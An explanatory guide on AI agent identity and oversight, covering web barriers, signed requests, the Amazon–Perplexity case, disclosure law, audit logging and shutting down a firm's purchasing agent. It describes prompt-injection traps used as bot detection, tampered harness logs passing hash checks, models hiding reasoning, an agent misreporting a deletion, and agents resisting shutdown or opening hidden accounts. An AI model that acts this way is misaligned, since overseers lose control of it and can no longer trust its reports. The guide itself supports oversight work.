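In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous AI agents. He calls the emails "vaguely coherent" and does not vouch for their contents (Schneier, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*).

The first sender, which signed its message Tenner, wrote that it had a rented server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise that to $10. Its rules barred it from using its operator's identity, forging documents, defeating identity checks, or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. It reported that identity verification had never blocked it in twenty hours, because other barriers always stopped it first.

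| Barrier | Where Tenner met it | Would it stop the furniture firm's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Four Mastodon sites, most Lemmy sites, Substack and two domain-name services | Yes, unless a person completes the sign-up |
| Address reputation | GitHub and Hacker News | Probably not, if it connects from the firm's office |
| Account age | The forum lemmy.world, which deleted a post because the account was under seven days old | Only for the first week |
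| Payment delays | Stripe, PayPal and three other services, which take about two days to pay out | No, because it has no 24-hour deadline |
| Computing power | Reddit, whose sign-up page needs a full browser | No, if its server has enough memory |

The last two barriers came from Tenner's assignment and its small server, so they are weak evidence of how websites treat agents in general. The email also doesn't show that identity checks are lenient, because the payment companies might have asked for a passport if Tenner had stayed long enough to collect money.

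Tenner's main complaint was that a bot that wants a label has no way to get one. It wrote that it declared itself an AI in the first line of every post, but that sites refused declared and undeclared bots in the same way. This is plausible, since a CAPTCHA doesn't read a visitor's posts, but the email describes no test in which the same agent tried each site both with and without declaring itself an AI. The email is also unclear about Hacker News, stating first that the site refused Tenner's address outright, then that the site let it register and hid its posts.

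Email was much more open. Tenner set up its own mail server without buying a domain or giving a card or phone number, and six of its seven messages went through. A smaller mail host refused the seventh because the server's address had no matching name on record. Seven messages are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result fits the other evidence that an agent can get a mailbox more easily than an account.

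The second sender had surveyed Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. It contacted 497 sites, got answers from 477, and found that 257 of them require new members to write an application. Eight of those application forms contained an instruction aimed at machines:

8 ÷ 257 = 3.1%

The application form on lemmy.ml, the largest site, includes a line instructing bots to ignore everything above it and type the answer to 24+24. People skip the line, so a language model that follows it and answers 48 reveals that it is a bot. Another form includes an instruction to list "safety" as an interest, written in 59 characters that browsers don't display. Both forms use prompt injection as a defence. Only three of the eight instructions require an answer that a program can check, and a better model may recognise the trap.

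According to the email, 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users, or about 13%, belong to a site with such a trap. But lemmy.ml alone accounts for 58,455 of them. The other seven sites have 8,655 users between them, or 1.6% of the network's total.

The survey is stronger evidence than Tenner's experience because seven of the eight forms are publicly visible and the sender published its tool, so others can repeat the count. But it covers only volunteer-run forums, which have different concerns from a shop that wants customers. Tenner's experience is a single case, told by the party that failed. It can show that a named site had a barrier on a particular day, but not how often agents meet that barrier. Agents also make mistakes about their own actions, as Ash did when it claimed to have deleted a secret. An email can't prove that an agent wrote it without a person's help.

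Unlike Tenner, the furniture firm has a person who can sign up on its agent's behalf. When a supplier's site shows a CAPTCHA, the simplest solution is for the office manager to complete the sign-up herself and tell the supplier that an agent will use the account.

### How an agent can sign its requests

Browsers already send a label, called a user-agent string, that names the program making the request. Any program can copy another's label, so it proves nothing. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a stronger label, usually known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major at Google. With the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

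1. The firm creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key on its server and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's program notes the supplier's domain name, the address of the published key, the current time and an expiry time. It signs this note with the private key and attaches the note and signature to the request.
3. The supplier's site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the times.
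4. The site applies its own policy. It can admit the agent, limit how many requests it makes, or refuse it.

The supplier doesn't need to have heard of the firm. If a request is unsigned, the supplier's site can refuse it and ask for a signature, which gives an honest agent a way to identify itself.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a private key that matches a public key published at that address. Meunier and Major note that it does not show who operates the agent or whether the agent is benign. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If a site blocks him, he can register another domain the next day.

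Signatures are most useful when a site has dealt with the agent before. A supplier can recognise an agent whose firm paid for its last six orders, and a stranger can't imitate that agent without stealing its key. Like key-bound tokens, signatures don't stop a misled agent from placing a bad order.

The signature may also cover less than the supplier assumes. The draft lets an agent sign little more than the site's name and the times when the signature was created and expires, and it recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Until the signature expires, anyone who sees it can attach it to a different request to the same site. Even if the signature covers the page address, it doesn't cover the contents of the order unless the agent adds a fingerprint of them. Otherwise, someone who intercepted an order for 40 hinges could change it to 400 and the signature would still be valid. A supplier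 can prevent simple copying by requiring a fresh random number in every signature.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the draft provides no way to revoke one. The firm can only remove the public key from its domain and wait for websites to refresh their copies. In the draft's example, a site may keep a copy for 24 hours, so a site that fetched the key just before the firm removed it may accept the thief's requests for almost another day.

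### Telling apart the customers of one large agent

A consumer agent such as ChatGPT's may sign every user's requests with the same company key. Meunier and Major forbid keys tied to an individual person, so that websites can't use the keys to track people. But if someone uses the agent to try stolen cards on a website, the site can't distinguish that person from the agent's other users. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem, in which servers can identify the intermediary but not the user.

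One answer is a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one account. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site can use it to act against a single account behind a shared agent. A coalition, whose members Rijo says are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF. Each site should receive a different code, because using the same one at every site would bring back the tracking that Flanagan worries about.

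A site that already knows a customer could also vouch for her to other sites. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes anonymous tokens, announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, that a site can issue to someone it knows from her logins or purchases. Her agent can present the token at another site, which learns that someone trusts her but not who she is. These tokens suit individuals better than the furniture firm, which wants suppliers to know its name.

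### Which agents sign and which sites check

Several large companies already sign some of their agents' requests. In August 2025 Cloudflare introduced a "signed agents" category for agents that act for end users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes these from crawlers that collect information for one company. tianpan.co's *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem* (2026) names ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose and the browser company Browserbase among the first participants. It adds that Amazon's cloud business signs requests from its browser tool for agents so that the agents can skip CAPTCHAs at sites that check signatures.

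*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome found Meta starting later, signing some of Muse's requests from around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. Few of Muse's requests were signed by the end of the month, so most were still no easier to tell from an impostor's.

Small operators may find it hard to benefit. Agent Community, which criticises Cloudflare's programme and has its own verification scheme, writes that an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. A purchasing agent that places three orders a week might never qualify. Its operator could still publish a key, but a site that relies on Cloudflare's list might ignore it.

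The standard is unfinished. The IETF working group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and promised to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". But in July the draft by Meunier and Major was still an individual submission with no formal standing, and they revised it again in August.

Websites also need a way to publish their rules for agents. Many use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but it can't express that an agent may place orders but not post reviews. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a similar file for such rules. It argues that many agents would comply if they knew the rules, so sites could concentrate their defences on the rest. The file can't make anyone obey, and a site that earns its money from human visitors may forbid all agents.

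### Whether a site should refuse agents without a signature

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends that a service take three steps when an agent asks to do something important. The service should verify the operator's signature, confirm that the person's permission covers that exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a requirement to ask the person again. It should then send the person a receipt so she can challenge what the agent did.

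Loosemore's briefing gives the rule for the first check as "No signature, no entry". Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature, and that their draft gives no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. Loosemore's concession that some agents work inside the customer's ordinary browser and may look exactly like her supports their view. His rule would turn away an honest agent that has no key yet and admit one that hides in a browser. His other two checks are more useful, especially the site's own limits, which work whether a person or a program places the order.

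### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US court case on refusing agents involves an agent that did not identify itself. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop for them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. It had little reason to use one, since Amazon had already refused to authorise its products.

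Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists Amazon's complaints that Comet broke its terms, made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk. On 9 March 2026 the trial court barred the assistant while the case continued. The court reasoned that the assistant needed Amazon's authorisation even if it had the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

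On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before the court, the customer accessed Amazon through her own computer, so Perplexity did not. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the trial court.

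The decision is narrow. The law firm ZwillGen notes that it leaves open whether a developer could be liable for its agent on other grounds, and whether a developer might control an agent so closely that the developer counts as accessing the site. The second question could matter for agents such as Muse and OpenAI's dots, which don't depend on the user's own machine. In comments below McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company whose software helped brokers buy tickets quickly. Amazon might therefore still win on a different legal theory.

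### The case for refusing agents and the case for sending them

A shop that lets an agent buy from it takes on some of the risk. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the shop handles the return, and if a thief controls the agent, the shop may lose the goods. Some companies want payment. Owen (2026), in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*, summarises a report by The Verge that Yelp allows only agents that pay for its data licence, and that Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so its safety objections also suit its business.

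Customers want agents because they save time. The blog Educated Guesswork compares them to the personal assistants that executives have and most people can't afford, but warns that users have to trust them a great deal. Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity defending "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". The appeals judges also gave weight to consumer choice. Blocking agents also stops harmless errands. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) describes sites ejecting agents at the last moment, and reports that Meta and other companies are working on a common standard for authorised agents.

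The customers' case is strongest for an ordinary purchase that they could make themselves, at a normal speed and from an account they own. The furniture firm's order for forty hinges is a good example. Their case is much weaker when thousands of agents check the same prices every minute, or when the shop can't limit what a misled agent might do.

### Terms of service

The ruling left Amazon free to set conditions for its own customers, according to a footnote in the opinion. Amazon's conditions on agents apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. A customer who sends a forbidden agent may therefore break her contract with Amazon even if the agent's developer breaks no hacking law.

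Amazon soon used those conditions. On 21 September Engadget reported that Amazon had barred Muse from shopping on its site and called it a safety risk (Fielding, 2026, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no label of its own that robots.txt could name, and because Amazon could no longer use the CFAA. Meta began signing Muse's requests three weeks later. The signatures would help Amazon block Muse more accurately, though they could also help it admit Muse one day.

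The furniture firm is in the same position as Amazon's customer, because it holds the accounts and runs the agent. If it breaks a supplier's terms, the most likely penalty is a closed account, and the firm could then lose its discount and credit terms. Before the agent first logs in, the office manager should search the supplier's terms for words such as "automated", "robot", "agent" and "share your login". If the terms forbid agents or are unclear, she can ask the supplier for written permission that names the agent and says what it will do. A small supplier may never have considered the question, and a regular customer has a good chance of getting permission.

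### What the law requires an agent to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. They must learn this by the first interaction. Houthoff's *AI Act* says the aim is to prevent deception and that the duty applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk. The separate Digital Omnibus law postponed only some duties under the article, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). One was the duty to label AI-generated content, which existing systems had to meet by 2 December 2026, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*.

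Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people there use their system's output. An American furniture firm whose agent emails a hinge maker in Italy should assume that the rule applies. A firm that buys its agent can expect the seller to build in the disclosure, but shouldn't switch it off. If the firm builds the agent and runs it under its own name, it may count as the provider.

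Cooley gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the Act uses whichever is lower. If the furniture firm had a turnover of €4 million, its maximum would be:

3% × €4,000,000 = €120,000

Article 50 protects people, so it doesn't clearly require an agent to declare itself to a sign-up form that only software reads. The supplier's terms matter more in that case. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to deceive a person about its artificial identity in order to bring about a sale, but the law doesn't require every bot to announce itself.

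### What the purchasing agent should say

A firm that always discloses that its agent is an AI doesn't have to work out which country's law applies to each message. The disclosure should name the firm and a person to contact, since a supplier can't tell from "I am an AI" alone who will pay.

| Where | What to say | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Enter "Purchasing agent (AI)" as the user and the office manager as the contact | Ticking "I am not a robot", or inventing a first name and surname |
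| Email | Use the sender name "Purchasing (AI agent)" and end with "An AI system wrote this message. To reach a person, contact our office manager", followed by her number | Putting the disclosure only in small print below a long signature |
| Phone calls | Open with "Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for" and the firm's name, then give the reason for the call | Waiting until someone asks, or adding fake typing and coughs |

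If a form has no suitable field, the manager can disclose the agent by emailing the supplier on the day she opens the account, which also leaves a record of the disclosure. On calls, the disclosure doesn't replace the prior consent that US law may require. If the person who answers would rather speak to a human, the agent should offer a call back from the manager and end the call.

Disclosure carries a risk, because a criminal who learns that an agent reads the mailbox also learns that planted instructions might work. But an agent that replies within a minute at three in the morning has probably already revealed that it isn't a person. The message shouldn't include the agent's spending cap, the model it runs on or which requests need approval, since a supplier doesn't need these details and an attacker could use them.

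Some suppliers will still refuse the agent. The firm shouldn't respond by removing the label and trying again from another address, because that would knowingly break the supplier's rules and put the account at risk. The agent can still use an emailed price list to prepare orders for the manager to place.

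## Keeping records, suspending the agent and closing its accounts

Suppose forty hinges arrive and the office manager doesn't remember asking for them. She wants to know why the agent bought them, and she may want to suspend it until she finds out. She can do this only if the firm was already keeping proper records and she closes the agent's accounts in an order that doesn't lock her out of them.

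### What to write down about each purchase

This log line would not help her:

```
2026-12-07 09:14 order placed OK
```

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, criticise records of this kind. Their example is "payment executed", which has no link to what the user wanted or who approved it. A useful record of the same purchase might look like this:

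```
{
  "time": "2026-12-07 09:14:22",
  "agent": "purchasing-01",  "copy": 14,  "task": 212,
  "on_behalf_of": "office-manager",
  "permission": "order-token-5831 (hinges, up to 40)",
  "had_read": ["parts list floor 3, version 6", "email 1182"],
  "action": "order 40 hinges, deliver to workshop",
  "result": "accepted, wholesaler's reference W-70412",
  "written_by": "broker"
}
```

The manager can now open version 6 of the parts list and see whether the third floor needed the hinges. If it didn't, she can check whether email 1182 contained a planted instruction. Because text can steer an agent, the list of what it had read is often the best clue to why it acted. The record should point to those documents rather than copy them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log, with the agent's reasoning and the personal data it retrieved, is a valuable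 target for attackers.

A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, as Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Agents*. If orders above forty hinges need the manager's approval, a log without quantities can't show whether the agent obeyed, however many lines it has. Even a proposed standard leaves this gap. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that an IETF working group has adopted. In the June text, Kasselman and his co-authors require seven items:

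- the agent's identifier
- the person or system it acted for
- the service it used
- the action it requested and the decision on that request
- the time and a reference number
- any risk assessment behind the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with the reason

Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this list doesn't include the details of the action, such as the recipient of an email. The furniture firm should add the quantity, price and delivery address.

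The log should also include refused attempts. If the broker refuses an order for 400 hinges and the agent then places ten orders for 40 each, each of those orders looks normal by itself.

Developers can also record the agent's written reasoning, including plans it rejected, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a test, but also cites evidence that models trained with penalties for such reasoning can learn to hide what they are doing. The manager should treat the reasoning as the agent's own account of its motives and give more weight to the wholesaler's order list.

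### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The program that runs an agent, called its harness, passes the model's requests to its tools and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. One of them, SWE-agent, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sends several together, the harness rejects them and saves neither the requests nor the rejection. With one model, the records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing requests, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

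A common way to protect logs is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. When Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent messages in 28 runs, its hash chain passed every check. Careful reading was also unreliable. The AI model with the fewest false alarms detected 49% of altered records, and groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37%.

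The researchers did much better with a second record, written outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used coding tasks in a sandbox, but the method suits purchasing even better because every order already involves another company with its own records.

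The furniture firm can therefore have the broker write the purchase log and the mail server write the email log, on storage that the agent's program can't open. Once a month, someone should compare them with the suppliers' order lists. If the broker's log has 31 orders and the wholesaler's has 32, one order bypassed the broker, perhaps through an old key. Zhao gives a similar invented case, in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway shows four. The signature is valid, but it covers only the three logged emails. The gateway doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, since a person might have used the same account. Giving the agent an account that nobody else uses removes that problem.

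Approvals need a second record too. If the only evidence that the manager approved an order is a "yes" in the agent's own chat window, the agent's program wrote that evidence. The login service should also record the approval and the quantity approved.

### Why access outlasts the "Disable" button

If an administrator disables an agent's identity in Microsoft's Entra directory, the directory immediately stops issuing tokens to it. But according to Microsoft, an access token lasts an hour by default, so one issued a minute earlier may keep working for another 59 minutes. An older answer on Microsoft's support site, *How to revoke token*, states that access tokens can't be revoked and can be set to last from ten minutes to a day. Microsoft has since added continuous access evaluation, which lets an administrator cut off a token in near real time, but only at services that support it.

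Some connected applications keep their own user lists and copy changes from the directory, typically every 20 to 40 minutes. For applications that don't copy changes this way, Microsoft tells companies to develop a manual process.

Most of the purchasing agent's outside accounts will need the manual process. Microsoft notes that agent identities can't use single sign-on, which lets one directory login open many websites. The hinge supplier's site therefore has its own password for the agent, and disabling the agent in Entra has no effect there. If the agent is already logged in, its session may stay open after a password change, unless the site has a "sign out everywhere" button. The wholesaler issues its own tokens, so the firm has to cancel them there.

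### Shutting down the purchasing agent

The agent has one directory account with a mailbox, four live tokens, a phone number and six outside accounts. The tokens open its mailbox, the parts lists, the stock system and the office chat. The manager decides to shut the agent down at two o'clock on a Thursday.

1. **14:00, stop the running copies.** The firm's IT contractor stops all twenty copies, and also the program that starts new ones. He saves the agent's memory and instructions before anyone wipes the machine. Stopping the copies comes first because an agent that suddenly can't log in may try to recover its access, for example by requesting a password reset.
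2. **14:05, disable the identity.** He has to disable the agent identity itself, not just the user account that holds the mailbox. Rencore, which sells software for managing such accounts, calls an agent "half-decommissioned" if only the user account is off, because the identity can still get tokens and act with its own permissions.
3. **14:10, take control of the mailbox and number.** The manager gets access to the mailbox, deletes any forwarding rules and sends herself a test message to check that mail still arrives. She redirects the number's texts to her own phone and changes the password for the phone company's account.
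4. **14:20, reset and then close the outside accounts.** At each site she changes the password, ends all sessions, cancels keys and tokens, and removes saved payment cards. She starts with the suppliers that give the firm credit. She can close each account once she has downloaded its order history and the last delivery has arrived.
5. **Weeks later, release the number.** She does this only when no remaining account uses it.

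If a thief might have copied the agent's key, two people should do the first two steps at the same time, because stopping the firm's copies doesn't stop the thief's.

Suppose the directory issued the four tokens at 13:08, 13:21, 13:37 and 13:55. When the contractor disables the identity at 14:05, they have 3, 16, 32 and 50 minutes left. They run out in parallel, so four one-hour tokens can never last more than an hour in total. If their ages are random, the longest-lived of the four will have on average

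60 × 4 ÷ 5 = 48 minutes

left. The outside accounts take longer. At ten minutes each, the manager finishes resetting the sixth at 15:20, which is 25 minutes after the last token expires. A phone call asking the hinge supplier's sales desk to freeze the account might be faster than its website.

The next table shows why she needs the mailbox and the number until the end. It assumes that someone registered three of the accounts to the agent's own mailbox, against the advice to use a recovery address that only people can read.

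| Outside account | Password resets go to | Login codes go to | Harder to recover if she first… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge supplier | Manager's recovery address | Agent's number | releases the number |
| Wholesaler | Manager's recovery address | Nowhere, it uses tokens | – |
| Drawer-runner supplier | Manager's recovery address | Agent's number | releases the number |
| Timber merchant | Agent's mailbox | Agent's number | does either |
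| Courier | Agent's mailbox | Nowhere | deletes the mailbox |
| Parts catalogue | Agent's mailbox | Nowhere, it emails sign-in links | deletes the mailbox |

Deleting the mailbox first would cut off the usual way into three accounts, and releasing the phone number first would also cut off three. Doing both would cut off five, all but the wholesaler's. She would then have to persuade those five companies that she speaks for an agent whose email address and phone number no longer work. Meanwhile, any saved payment cards would stay in the accounts.

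Mistakenly deleting an agent's mailbox is easier to fix than mistakenly releasing its phone number. If the address is on the firm's own domain, the firm can create it again and receive new password-reset messages, though the old correspondence may be gone. It might not be able to recover an address on a mailbox seller's domain. The firm can't count on getting a released number back before the carrier reassigns it.

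### Suspending the agent while someone investigates

If the manager only wants to find out what went wrong, the firm should go through the first three steps, change the outside passwords and close nothing. Microsoft also recommends disabling an agent to investigate it and deleting it only to retire it. A disabled identity stays in the directory with its settings, while a deleted one is permanently removed after 30 days. That may be too soon, since the intruders in the Context.ai case went unnoticed for about two months. The firm should keep logs for at least that long. Microsoft says Entra's security warnings about agents can be viewed for up to 90 days, so the firm should export any that matter.

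Ezell and colleagues say investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools from the companies that build and run it. For the furniture firm, these records include the model version, the instructions in force on the day and the broker's rules. The manager should save them before anyone tries a fix, because a corrected instruction file no longer shows what the agent was following.

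Restarting a suspended agent should require a second person. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) reproduces a September change to Microsoft's documentation clarifying that a sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on.

If an agent really has been taken over, Microsoft tells companies to replace its credentials before re-enabling it. In Entra, the credentials are held only on the blueprint, which Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) confirmed by testing. Replacing them therefore means updating the software of every agent that shares the blueprint.

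After permanently closing an agent, the contractor should check for himself that its user accounts are gone, because Microsoft's documentation is contradictory. One page states that deleting a blueprint also deletes its agents and their user accounts, though the clean-up may start hours or days later. Another states that the user accounts remain, unable to log in, until someone deletes them by hand. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to the documentation, reports that one page included a question to Microsoft's engineers about which was true. Microsoft has since removed the question.

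### When the sponsor has left

Microsoft says that when an agent's sponsor leaves the company, Entra makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. The agent therefore always has a sponsor, but the new one may never have heard of it. The firm should give any new sponsor two weeks to confirm in writing what the agent is for, and suspend the agent if no answer comes. Administrators call this a scream test, because they switch something off and wait to hear who complains. It is safe for a purchasing agent, since the worst likely result is a late order, but not for an agent that pays wages or monitors alarms. Someone should trace the work those agents do before suspending them.

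Microsoft is also previewing automatic rules. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes one that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. An agent that helps only with the annual stocktake would be disabled but not deleted, because deletion comes a full year after disabling.

This rule catches idle agents, but an orphaned agent that places an order every Tuesday never counts as idle and can do more harm. A second preview feature works better for that case because it can require sponsors to confirm periodically that they still need the agent.

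### Finding accounts that the agent opened by itself

An agent with a mailbox and a phone number can sign up for things, as AgentMail says some did on its own site. It might register with a parts catalogue to see a price, and nobody would know that the account existed. The register can't list such accounts, so the firm has to look for the traces that they leave elsewhere:

- messages on the mail server with words such as "welcome", "verify your email" or "your trial"
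- texts that contain codes from companies not in the register
- visits to sign-up pages in the firm's network log
- unfamiliar entries in the agent's password store
- small or recurring charges on any card that the agent can use

She should search the mail server's archive, since the agent may have deleted messages from its mailbox. If she finds a second mailbox, she has to search that too, because the agent could have used it to open more accounts.

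Two separate searches also give a rough idea of how many accounts both have missed. Suppose the mail search finds eight accounts and the network log shows six, with four on both lists. The network log has caught four of the eight accounts in the mail search, or half. If it catches half of all accounts, and it found six, the total is about

8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

The two lists contain 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different accounts, so about two are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because an account that leaves few traces in one place tends to leave few in the other.

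Larger companies also have to find agents that nobody registered. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that agents made with earlier versions of its tools may appear in the directory as ordinary applications, so a list of agent identities will miss them. It also warns that blocking agent identities altogether may push teams to run their agents under generic accounts, where they are harder to spot. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the security company Orchid, recommends comparing what each agent was approved to do with what it actually does. That would expose a purchasing agent that keeps logging in to a site no one mentioned when the agent was approved.

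The manager can close each account she finds or add it to the register with a new password and her own recovery address. She should first check whether the agent accepted a contract or a free trial that will turn into a paid subscription.

### Practising the shutdown

The firm should rehearse the shutdown twice a year, on a quiet afternoon, with the deputy in charge because the manager may be on holiday when a real shutdown is needed. Before the drill, the contractor sets up a test program that uses the agent's existing tokens and sessions to make a harmless request to each service every minute, such as looking up the price of a hinge. The deputy then follows the written instructions to shut the agent down, but leaves all accounts open.

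The main measurement is the time between the decision to stop and the last request that each service accepts. The time at which someone clicked "Disable" is much less informative. A drill might produce these results:

| Service | Last accepted request after the decision | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mailbox | 52 minutes | Ask for shorter tokens |
| Wholesaler | 3 hours | Add its token page to the instructions |
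| Hinge supplier | Still working the next morning | Find out how to end open sessions |

The deputy should also count the accounts found during the drill that weren't in the register, and note every step that needed a password only the manager had. Then she can pick one order from the previous month and try to work out from the records who wanted it, which copy of the agent placed it and what that copy had read. If she can't do this in half an hour for an ordinary order, she will struggle with a disputed one.

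Finally, the contractor restores the agent and times how long that takes too. A firm that needs two days to restore its purchasing agent will hesitate to stop it on suspicion alone.

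## Whether separate identities make agents easier or harder to oversee

Overseeing an agent means being able to see what it does, find out who is responsible for it and stop it. The furniture firm can rehearse a shutdown because it knows which accounts its agent has and can get back into each one. Some people think separate identities make all three parts of oversight easier. Others think an agent with its own inbox, phone number and accounts can more easily act unobserved, and two incidents in 2026 gave that view some support.

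### Tracing one agent across many services

Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent send the same enquiry to thirty suppliers every few minutes. Each supplier can block the agent, but none of them knows about the others, and a blocked agent can move on to another supplier.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent show the same ID to every service it uses. The ID would uniquely identify one "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. It would also contain or link to information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it. If a faulty agent dealt with thirty suppliers, they could all report the same ID to the company that runs the AI system, and that company could find the instance and stop it. An API key can't do this because it identifies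 its holder at only one service.

The links between IDs matter most when an agent creates other agents to help it. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent creates several helpers at different AI companies and has them make scam calls. The phone provider records each helper's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and his co-authors concede that the police might also find them by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. They recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

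An ID also has to be hard to fake. If a fraudster can attach the furniture firm's ID to his own agent, suppliers will blame the firm for his spam. Digital signatures help, but Chan and colleagues advise investigators against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

An instance's ID doesn't necessarily identify anyone who can pay for damage the agent causes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes "identity binding", which means confirming a person's or company's identity and linking it to the agent. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate, which can be traced to a driver through a registry. Suppliers would be more willing to deal with an agent if they could get compensation from someone, and the link could help show that the agent had agreed to a contract on a firm's behalf.

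In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a "common identity system" that covers AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS describes the requirement as a digital birth certificate for each agent. Cossa argued that security staff used to give every user as little access as possible, but an agent that works independently needs a lot. The agencies did not yet have a shared system, and his office planned to start testing tools in the autumn.

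Cossa's proposal is easier to carry out than a scheme for the whole web, because an intelligence agency controls its own networks and can refuse to connect an unregistered agent. The furniture firm can do the same on its own server. It can also close the agent's login without affecting the office manager's, although a token may keep working for up to an hour.

### How an agent's own accounts can hide it

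The office manager is less likely to notice trouble in the agent's mailbox than in her own. If a supplier complains, the agent may reply and the manager may never learn of it.

The agent can also use its mailbox and phone number to open other accounts that the firm never issued. If those accounts have different names, the agent can pose as several people. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe this as a Sybil attack, in which someone creates many fake identities to undermine a system such as an online vote. The attack works wherever people treat the number of supporters as evidence, including in product reviews and public consultations.

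A separate identity can also protect the operator from blame. The manager has to answer for messages sent under her own name, but someone who runs an agent under an invented name can read the complaints, stay silent and later deny having told the agent to do anything. All of this can happen just because an operator doesn't check on the agent, even if the agent isn't trying to escape control.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

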